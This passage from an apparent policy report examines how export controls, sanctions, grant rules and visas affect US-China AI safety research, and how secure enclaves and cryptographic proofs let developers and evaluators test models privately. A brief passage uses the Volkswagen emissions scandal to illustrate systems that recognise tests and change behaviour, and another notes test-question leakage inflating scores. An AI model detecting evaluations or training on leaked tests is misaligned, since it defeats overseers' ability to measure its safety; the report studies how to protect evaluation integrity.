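That doesn't put weights outside the EAR. An unreleased American model is an item of US origin, and its owner can't claim the research exclusion while keeping it secret. If no other class on the control list fits, the weights would be EAR99. On that reading, a company might not need a licence to send them to an unlisted Chinese university, provided no rule about military or other forbidden uses applied. Officials who restrict the chips so tightly are unlikely to be content with this, and BIS could create a new class at any time.

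The gap matters less for joint testing than it seems, because companies guard their weights for commercial reasons whatever the law allows. Outside testers usually send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, and some could work inside a secure enclave instead.

### Renting controlled chips from abroad

The same November rule tightened the law on computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on such chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

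BIS had earlier told companies that the service of renting out computing capacity itself fell outside the EAR, because the provider wasn't sending its customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. That limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre already above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, but the law firms' summaries mention no exemption for research.

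A joint safety project could trigger this rule even though testing an existing model usually takes far fewer than 750 chips. BIS adds up everything that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies from the restricted countries. Suppose a centre in Singapore already rents the equivalent of 740 chips to Chinese firms, and a Chinese AI company wants 20 more for a joint study. The operator would have to apply for a licence or turn the study away. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The restriction applies to companies, and it isn't obvious whether a Chinese public university counts as one.

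Lawyers question two parts of the rule. BIS supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows everything BIS has done. BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal before November. In its view, supplying chips to a data centre already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS wants violators to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls this reading of the earlier law contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

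### The NeurIPS dispute

Sanctions caused the year's most public quarrel over joint AI research, and it began with a link in a handbook.

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, belongs to a California foundation that has to obey American law. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published its handbook of rules for authors. It said it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool so authors could look up their employers.

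The tool returns organisations on the SDN list and others under much narrower measures, including Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC appeared to be excluded, although a ban on buying a company's shares doesn't cover reviewing its papers. Some news reports described the rule as covering only the SDN list, which doesn't match the foundation's later explanation.

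The China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS. On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The next day CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, CAST said it would instead fund trips to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics, and would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research output in its funding programmes.

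Researchers elsewhere objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers even though the rule didn't affect her.

The organisers gave way on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. They replaced the link with one to the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies (the SDN list), reworded the policy and apologised. NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The foundation says it never meant to exceed its legal obligations and that its policy matches those of other international conferences. Organisations on the SDN list remain excluded.

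CAST kept its boycott anyway. The Wire China reported some weeks later that the association still wouldn't count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work, and that Chinese scientific bodies had asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS reviews said that many of his peers wouldn't submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

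In 2025, before the withdrawal, China presented more NeurIPS papers than the United States, and Tsinghua overtook Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. The 2026 conference runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. There appears to be no published count of Chinese papers or participants for 2026. The withdrawal wasn't complete, since NeurIPS lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group among its organisers.

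A similar dispute ended differently in 2004, when the US Treasury reversed its ruling that journals needed permission to edit papers from countries under American embargo. The reversal let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. It concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for an organisation on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

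### Pressure on the research exclusion

The exclusion for fundamental research goes back to a 1985 Reagan administration directive to leave such work unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. The wording in the EAR dates from 2016, and the exclusion was still in force in April 2026. But Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) finds signs that officials and members of Congress no longer accept the exclusion's premise that openness makes American science stronger.

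In early 2026 the Defense Department announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it supports. In February the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who held a position at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were written with the centre. The chairmen also raised a possible breach of a law that bars NASA from funding cooperation with China. The committees treated the co-authorship as a danger, although under BIS's answer about the Entity List, writing publishable papers with a listed body needs no export licence.

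Congress has considered going further. A bill introduced in September 2025 would bar federal funding for fundamental research with any Chinese university that does defence work. A defence bill amendment, which Congress didn't enact, would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign organisations.

None of this changes the answers for the four objects. The pressure comes through conditions on grants and staff, so a university can lose its funding over a collaboration that is legal under the EAR.

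### Chinese and European rules

The Beijing members of the team would also have to consider Chinese law. Since 2020, China's catalogue of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad, a term that regulators can interpret broadly. Rules from March 2024 waive the main data-export procedures for information from academic cooperation that contains no personal or important data. A file of invented jailbreak prompts would probably qualify, but transcripts of Chinese users' real conversations might not.

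Chinese officials can also act against individuals. The Standard reported that they barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. The case concerned an acquisition, but it may also make researchers wary of taking unpublished work abroad.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items requires a licence to send listed technology outside the EU, including by email. It exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose. Britain's rules contain the same research exemption. The American exemption depends instead on whether the researchers will publish, so an interpretability study kept private could qualify in Europe but not in the United States. A hacking test built for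 a regulator's use has a practical purpose, so in Europe it would be exempt only if it were published. The difference only matters for items on the control list, which few safety projects are likely to produce.

### What the controls protect and what they cost

The security case for controls is strongest for chips. Computing power is scarce, its owner can use it for military or civilian AI, and nobody can copy it from a journal. BIS (2026) defends the November rule by arguing that renting chips in a third country would otherwise defeat the ban on shipping them to China. Anyone who accepts that ban has little reason to object to closing this loophole.

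There is a similar case for protecting model weights, because whoever obtains them has the whole model. Oddly, the government has dropped the only control written for weights while extending its control over chips.

The case is weaker for publishable research. House committees have described how joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships can pass American know-how to the Chinese military. The committees are worried about what people teach each other while working together, and rules about finished papers, such as those in the NeurIPS handbook, would not stop that. Under the handbook, Huawei's engineers could still have read every paper at the conference, but the other participants would have lost the chance to review Huawei's.

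The rules also discourage many exchanges that they don't forbid. Ren Mengye of New York University, a NeurIPS organiser in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at a public American university said that everyone overreacts to be safe, and that his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa rules and past investigations of Chinese-born scholars also contribute, so export law is not the only cause. A study of 1.4 million publications by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found that joint AI work between the two countries peaked in 2019, three years before the first big chip controls.

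BIS could remove one of these burdens without loosening its controls on chips. It could publish an answer, as it did for the Entity List, stating that work still counts as fundamental research if the researchers withhold a jailbreak dataset until the developer has fixed the flaw.

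## Limits on funding, hiring and co-authorship

An American professor doesn't need an export licence to write a publishable paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, but she could still lose her grant over it. Governments can stop joint research without controlling any technology, because they fund much of that research and decide who may enter the country or a public laboratory.

An agency attaches a condition to a grant, such as a ban on work with certain foreign institutions, and the university accepts it with the money. The professor and a university official then certify that they comply. If they lied, the government can sue under the False Claims Act and recover three times its losses, so universities have good reason to read an unclear condition broadly. Limits on hiring, visas and travel take effect earlier, by keeping researchers from meeting or sharing a laboratory.

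Five American measures of this kind became public in 2026. A sixth, a visa limit that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August 2025, became final in July 2026. By late November, it was the only one of the six in force as a new regulation.

| Measure | Became public | Form | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign researchers at NIST | February | Spoken instructions, according to staff | NIST denied in March that any time cap existed |
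| NIH checks on foreign co-authors | May | Messages to individual grantees | No published rule known |
| NASA warnings about Chinese co-authors | May | Messages to grantees, citing a 2011 law | NASA says its policy hasn't changed |
| White House budget office's grant rule | 29 May | Proposed regulation | Congress has blocked it until 11 December |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) ban on work with listed entities | 8 July | Published notice of a future policy | Planned for fiscal year 2027 |
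| Four-year limit on student and exchange visas | August 2025, as a proposal | Regulation, final since July 2026 | In force since 15 September |

### What NIST told its foreign researchers

NIST houses CAISI, the American member of the Network. In February, Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site in Colorado, first reported that NIST was capping foreign researchers' stays at three years. Its sources said that graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two years of access, which could be extended by one year, and that the acting director would have to approve every agreement. Laboratories would also have to show that no qualified American was available. A science PhD takes five to seven years, so few foreign students could have finished one there. A government official estimated that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST were foreign guest researchers.

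NIST staff heard most of this from supervisors and at a meeting on 4 February. Reviews would start with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela and end with those from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). NIST scientists understood that the cap applied even to permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule exempts.

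NIST's written statements were milder. On 17 February it said that new criteria for foreign researchers were still under development, although sources told Boulder Reporting Lab that the agency was already changing people's agreements. On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, emailed staff that NIST had no explicit ban on any nationality and no time limit. By then some researchers had decided to leave. According to Boulder Reporting Lab's sources, NIST stopped shortening agreements but hadn't restored those it had already cut. Burkhardt said the agency was still reviewing its security rules.

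The researchers who described the limits worked mainly in quantum physics and precise measurement. Neither outlet reported that CAISI had lost anyone.

### The NSF ban on listed partners

NSF provides about a quarter of the federal money for basic research at American universities. Its letter of 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that nobody may spend NSF money on research with organisations on certain government lists or with their employees. Senior researchers on an NSF award also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one while the award lasts.

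The second ban extends beyond the funded project. Suppose a professor has NSF money for interpretability research and foundation money for a separate study of jailbreaks with a listed Chinese company. The jailbreak study may be legal, but if the company gives her free computing time, she has probably accepted research support and broken the condition on her NSF award.

The lists come from the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security and from the Federal Communications Commission, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). The ban in the letter applies only to organisations on these lists, although SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) describes it as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. The listed organisations include important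 partners for safety research, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in March 2025. A year earlier, the academy had hosted Western and Chinese scientists for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, objects that the US government made these lists for other purposes. The Entity List controls exports, and another list keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain. Neither forbids joint research. This is correct as a description of the law, but NSF is choosing not to fund joint research, and doesn't claim that the lists already forbid it.

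The ban has no firm starting date. NSF plans to introduce it together with new grant guidance, and FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, was still commenting on a revised draft of that guidance on 24 November. NSF has removed the draft's language anticipating the White House budget office's rule (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The removal doesn't necessarily affect the ban on listed partners, which NSF modelled on the Department of War's policy.

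Universities began preparing anyway. In July, North Dakota State University told its researchers to review their current collaborations, foreign posts and planned partnerships (Shirley, 2026, *New Restrictions on collaborations with certain foreign entities coming in FY 2027*).

### The budget office's proposed rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a much broader rule on 29 May. It would forbid using any federal grant for "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). The covered countries include foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" and countries under certain sanctions or national security restrictions. A law or a political appointee could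 allow exceptions.

The word "multilateral" matters most for safety research, because a professor with a federal grant could be unable to use it for a project with British, Japanese and Canadian partners if one Chinese university also took part. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Stand Up for Science, an American advocacy group, doubts that the other partners would all stop working with the Chinese university to keep the Americans in. Meetings such as the one behind the Singapore Consensus might also count as an "activity" with a covered entity, in which case Americans couldn't use grant money to attend.

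Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that the rule might even cover allies. He cited the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip exports to 17 EU countries at the end of the Biden administration. BIS has since withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so his example is probably out of date, but the wording of the rule he was discussing would still be broad.

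Stand Up for Science also argues that research under the rule could lose the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research. This is plausible, since a ban on working with certain countries might count as the kind of national security restriction that ends the exclusion. If so, a safety researcher who had dropped all her Chinese partners to keep her grant might still need to check the export rules before sharing unpublished results with a Canadian colleague.

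The rule is on hold. President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Section 157 of the law bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a similar one, until 11 December. OMB still arranged consultations with tribal governments in November ahead of final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

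Individual agencies may act before the proposed OMB grants rule takes effect. Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, reported that a coalition including the Association of American Universities had written to Congress about changes to grant rules. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule, claims that other agencies are writing parts of it into their own policies.

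### Foreign co-authors at NIH and NASA

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required approval since 2003 for projects with a "foreign component", a significant part of the scientific work that happens abroad. In May 2026 grantees said that parts of the agency now wanted them to ask permission for any co-author with a foreign affiliation, even if all the work had taken place in the United States. *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* (Brainard, 2026) reports that some said NIH had asked them to remove such papers from their annual progress reports. In 2017, 30% of papers from NIH-funded work had both American and foreign authors, so a strict reading of the rule would affect much research.

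Some written evidence supports these accounts. Washington University published a notice that NIH was flagging progress reports that listed papers with authors abroad. According to *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), one NIH institute also emailed some research centres asking them to promise that their authors wouldn't work again with the foreign co-authors it had flagged. But NIH had published no new formal guidance when the story broke.

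The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and renews in its spending bills, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can seek an exception by certifying to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. According to an analysis that Zhang cites, this procedure discourages NASA's leaders from even proposing joint projects.

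In 2026 NASA reportedly warned some grantees that papers with co-authors in China might have violated the Wolf Amendment. The amendment hadn't previously applied to Chinese citizens who weren't representing their government. Northwestern University now tells NASA-funded researchers that nobody with ties to a Chinese institution may take part, whatever their nationality. NASA told Rock-Torcivia that it had applied the law consistently since 2011 and had issued no new guidance. Both accounts could be true if the agency has started checking publications more closely under the old rule.

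The amendment allows multilateral projects that include China, which OMB's rule would not. The amendment also covers NASA's own spending as well as its grants, while OMB's rule would cover only grants and other awards.

### Chinese limits on travel and contact

Most of what outsiders know about China's restrictions on AI researchers comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information or that the Americans would detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, describe whom they had met. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek staff couldn't travel freely because the company's parent held their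 passports.

These reported limits, like the instructions at NIST, had no published text for researchers to read or challenge. China also uses funding openly to discourage some exchanges. CAST stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS, which made attendance harder without forbidding it.

The limits still allow some safety discussions. Chinese academics and company staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus, for example. Meetings in third countries avoid the American visa system and the warning about visiting the United States, but a company engineer who knows that officials may ask what she discussed is still under pressure.

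### What scientists lose with a foreign partner

Economists have studied what happens when a collaboration ends for reasons the researchers didn't choose. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, examined the deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Deaths are useful for such a study because they rarely depend on how promising the joint work was. But these were exceptional partners, and losing an ordinary one would probably reduce a scientist's output by less.

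*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists before and after the NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, especially on measures that weighted papers by impact.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publication records to study ethnically Chinese students and scientists. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Ethnically Chinese scientists there became 2 to 6% less productive. The study links this fall in productivity to hostility towards them, so it doesn't measure the effect of a co-authorship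 ban.

Chinese research may suffer too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that after the Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018, researchers in China who had previously worked with Americans produced lower-quality papers. Those who want to slow Chinese science could count this as a success. But Flynn and colleagues found no fall in the average productivity of scientists in China as they cited less American work.

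Rock-Torcivia also cites a 2023 survey, *Caught in the crossfire* by Xie, Lin and colleagues, in which 65% of researchers worried about collaborating with China. The survey covered about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, so the figure doesn't describe American researchers in general.

Joint US–China papers fell 20% between 2017 and 2024, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic restraint (cited in 胡). This count can't separate the effect of security rules from that of the pandemic or of changes in what scientists study.

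There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety. If the estimate from *Superstar Extinction* applied, a group that publishes 20 papers a year would publish one or two fewer after losing a foreign partner. The drop could be larger if the partner supplied something the group couldn't replace, such as Telugu annotators or knowledge of how Chinese companies test their models.

### Why governments restrict joint work

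The American government's concern predates the measures of 2026. A presidential memorandum from the last week of Trump's first term aimed to "protect intellectual capital" and discourage the misuse of research, according to Mayer Brown. The Biden administration kept it in place. The FBI says that Chinese talent programmes reward scientists for stealing technology, and that some programmes let scientists keep their American jobs, which give them access to unpublished data.

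The documented cases involve different problems. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He took them from his employer, so no rule about grants or co-authors would have stopped him. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with federal grants, of lying about his role in a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences, but not of theft. Better disclosure checks would have been the obvious remedy in his case.

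Military links are the best argument for a ban. In 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners and said more than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research. Even if all the results are public, a government can reasonably refuse to help train staff at a university that designs missiles.

### Whether case-by-case review is enough

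Germany's main research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), reviews the risks of international projects case by case. Its 2023 guidance, *Dealing with Risks in International Research Cooperation*, asks applicants to consider who the partner is, what the law and politics of the partner's country allow, and how someone might misuse the results. Applicants explain their reasoning in the proposal, and the DFG takes it into account when deciding on funding. The guidance does not list forbidden institutions.

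A reviewer using this method could distinguish between projects with the same partner. A paper comparing how often chatbots refuse harmful requests in Mandarin and English would probably pass. If the team also had jailbreak prompts that still worked, the reviewer might require it to withhold them from the partner until the developer had fixed the fault. A joint test of how well a model attacks power grids would probably fail. NSF's rule would forbid all three projects if the partner was on a list, but would not forbid even the power grid test if the partner wasn't.

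NSF already had a form of individual review, the TRUST framework, which it announced in 2024 and first applied to quantum research. Staff looked at foreign appointments, missing disclosures and possible military uses. The new policy replaces case-by-case approval with a full ban for listed organisations (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

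NSF argues that no safeguards are sufficient when the government has already judged a partner dangerous. It also expects a uniform rule to reduce paperwork. The second reason deserves some weight, because checking a name against a list takes minutes, while judging a hacking test requires someone who understands both AI and security. Many universities have nobody like that. Reviewers can also be overcautious, and a slow review can end a project just as a ban can.

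For publishable safety research, individual review still looks better than a list. It deals with misuse of the results at least as well, and it preserves low-risk work such as tests for biased answers. Neither method catches a scientist who lies. The government could still use its lists to decide which proposals need a close look, and refuse to fund work at institutions whose main purpose is military. This would limit review costs because most proposals have no listed partner.

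### Which limits reach safety research

Of the measures that name particular partners, the NSF ban will probably affect academic safety research the most. NSF funds a large share of American computer science, and in 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Under the ban, researchers could still work with listed partners using foundation or company money, provided they kept that work separate from their NSF awards and took no support from the partner. A bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced in May would remove that option by barring anyone with a federal grant from working with a listed entity on any project, according to Zhang.

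The NIH and NASA restrictions mainly affect peripheral safety research, such as a medical researcher's study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. OMB's rule would reach further if it took effect, because it covers every agency's grants and doesn't depend on a partner being on a list.

The grant rules don't directly cover CAISI's tests with other governments, because CAISI is part of an agency and doesn't depend on research grants. The rules therefore don't explain why CAISI was absent from the Network's third exercise. Companies that pay for their own safety research are also outside the grant rules, but the export rules still apply to them.

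The visa regulation applies to foreign students and exchange visitors regardless of their field or funding. They could previously stay until they finished their programme. The US government now admits them for at most four years, and those who need longer must apply for an extension, according to *DHS Finalizes Rule Ending “Duration of Status” for International Students* (Neely, 2026). Most foreign PhD students will need an extension, including, for example, a Canadian who works on alignment with an American professor and has no Chinese collaborators.

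## Working on models and data that a partner may not see

Even when the law, the grant and the visas all permit a joint test, each side may have something it refuses to show the other. Singapore's institute has private prompts for testing whether a model will produce content harmful in Singapore, and Google has the weights of its Gemini models. Google risks losing a product that cost a great deal to train if it shares the weights. If Singapore shares its prompts, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then score well without being safer.

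Leaked test questions are a common problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also contain information that a government wants to keep secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem involves more than the developer's model weights and the evaluator's questions. The evaluator also needs to know exactly which version of a model she tested, because the developer could release a different one. The developer wants to be sure that she stays within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch her work, but that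 exposes her questions.

The evaluator may also want to hide her methods, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne use the Volkswagen scandal to show why. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the car behaved. They suggest that the company couldn't have written the software without knowing the test procedure in such detail. An AI developer wouldn't need software like that, since the developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

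### Access on the developer's terms

Outside testers usually send their questions through an interface. This keeps the model's weights on the developer's computers, but it lets the developer read every question. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the testers have no good way to check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private set.

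Some developers could offer deeper access on their own premises or servers. Evaluators might then study a version of the model without safeguards, or examine the model's internal calculations as it answers. This allows more powerful tests, including interpretability research. It doesn't protect the evaluators' secrets, because their test code also runs on the developer's machines. In one proposed design, the developer has to read and approve all of the test code.

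The two sides could instead appoint an intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what both have agreed to share. This requires no new technology, but both sides must trust the intermediary with their secrets.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave does the intermediary's job in hardware. In the design by Trask and colleagues, a test runs as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with a suitable chip and starts the agreed software. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
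2. The chip produces a certificate containing a fingerprint of the software, and signs it using a secret that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This check is called attestation.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The chip encrypts everything in the machine's memory, so the company that operates the machine can't read it.
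5. Both parties approve the test code. The enclave runs it and sends the result to whichever of them they have chosen.
6. The machine shuts down and the temporary encryption keys disappear.

Neither party sees the other's secret. But both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anybody who obtained its signing keys could forge a certificate.

They also have to trust whoever houses the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks disclosed in 2025, both using a small device inserted between a computer's memory and its socket. The attacks work because the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text, which makes patterns recognisable. Attaching the device requires physical access to the machine, which the owner of the data centre already has.

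### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the PySyft software for such tests, ran the first trial between two organisations with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe testing GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Each side supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original.

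The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial used public material and so didn't protect anyone's real secrets.

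In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), compressed to fit into an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no graphics chip (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs these models. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, so the lack of a GPU accounted for a little under half of the extra cost. The enclave accounted for the rest, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine.

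In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced trials with a model it sells, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts. The technical report doesn't give the model's size, but the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but they take this figure from Nvidia and report no measurement of their own. They publish no scores, so the trial was a test of the procedure.

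The protection had gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

I think Google's role in attestation is the most serious of these. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that runs the data centre, but here that company also owned the model and vouched for the machine. The evaluators still gained some protection, because Google would have had to do something much more elaborate than log their prompts in order to cheat. A stricter trial would put the enclave in another company's data centre and let the evaluators check the certificate themselves.

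The largest models need many chips. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the report on the Gemini trial, considered enclaves impractical for frontier systems because a full-size model wouldn't fit into the protected part of a chip. The direct links between H100 chips are unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links. There appears to be no published trial in which two organisations tested a secret model spread over several machines.

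### Proving which model gave the answer

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from the model the developer says it used. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights. In practice, no other weights produce the same code. The evaluator then sends a question, and the developer returns an answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof on her own computer without access to the weights.

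If the developer also supplied proofs for the product it sells, the evaluator could confirm that customers were using the model she had tested, not a swapped version. But the developer still sees her questions, because it has to run the model on them.

Generating proofs used to be too slow for models of a useful size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method is far faster, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

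In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generates a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a company could afford it for a test but probably not for every customer.

Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and chooses the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. If the developer sells the original, the evaluator has tested a slightly different model.

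Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve by default checks one token and handles texts of 1,024 tokens.

The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | What the evaluator has to trust |
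|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The questions | The answers | The developer, about the model's version and what it does with the questions |
| Work on the developer's premises | The questions and test code | The answers and some of the model's inner workings | The developer, about the same things |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result, or nothing | The agreed result | The chip's maker, the machine's host and the software |
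| Cryptographic proof | The questions | The answers, and that the committed model gave them | The proof system, and the developer's handling of the questions |

An enclave can also produce lasting evidence. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, it publishes a certificate that links the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result. Anyone can then check that the score belongs to that model without seeing the model or the questions. Bucknall and colleagues call such tests verifiable audits, and suggest that a state could use them to convince others that its reports about its own AI systems are true.

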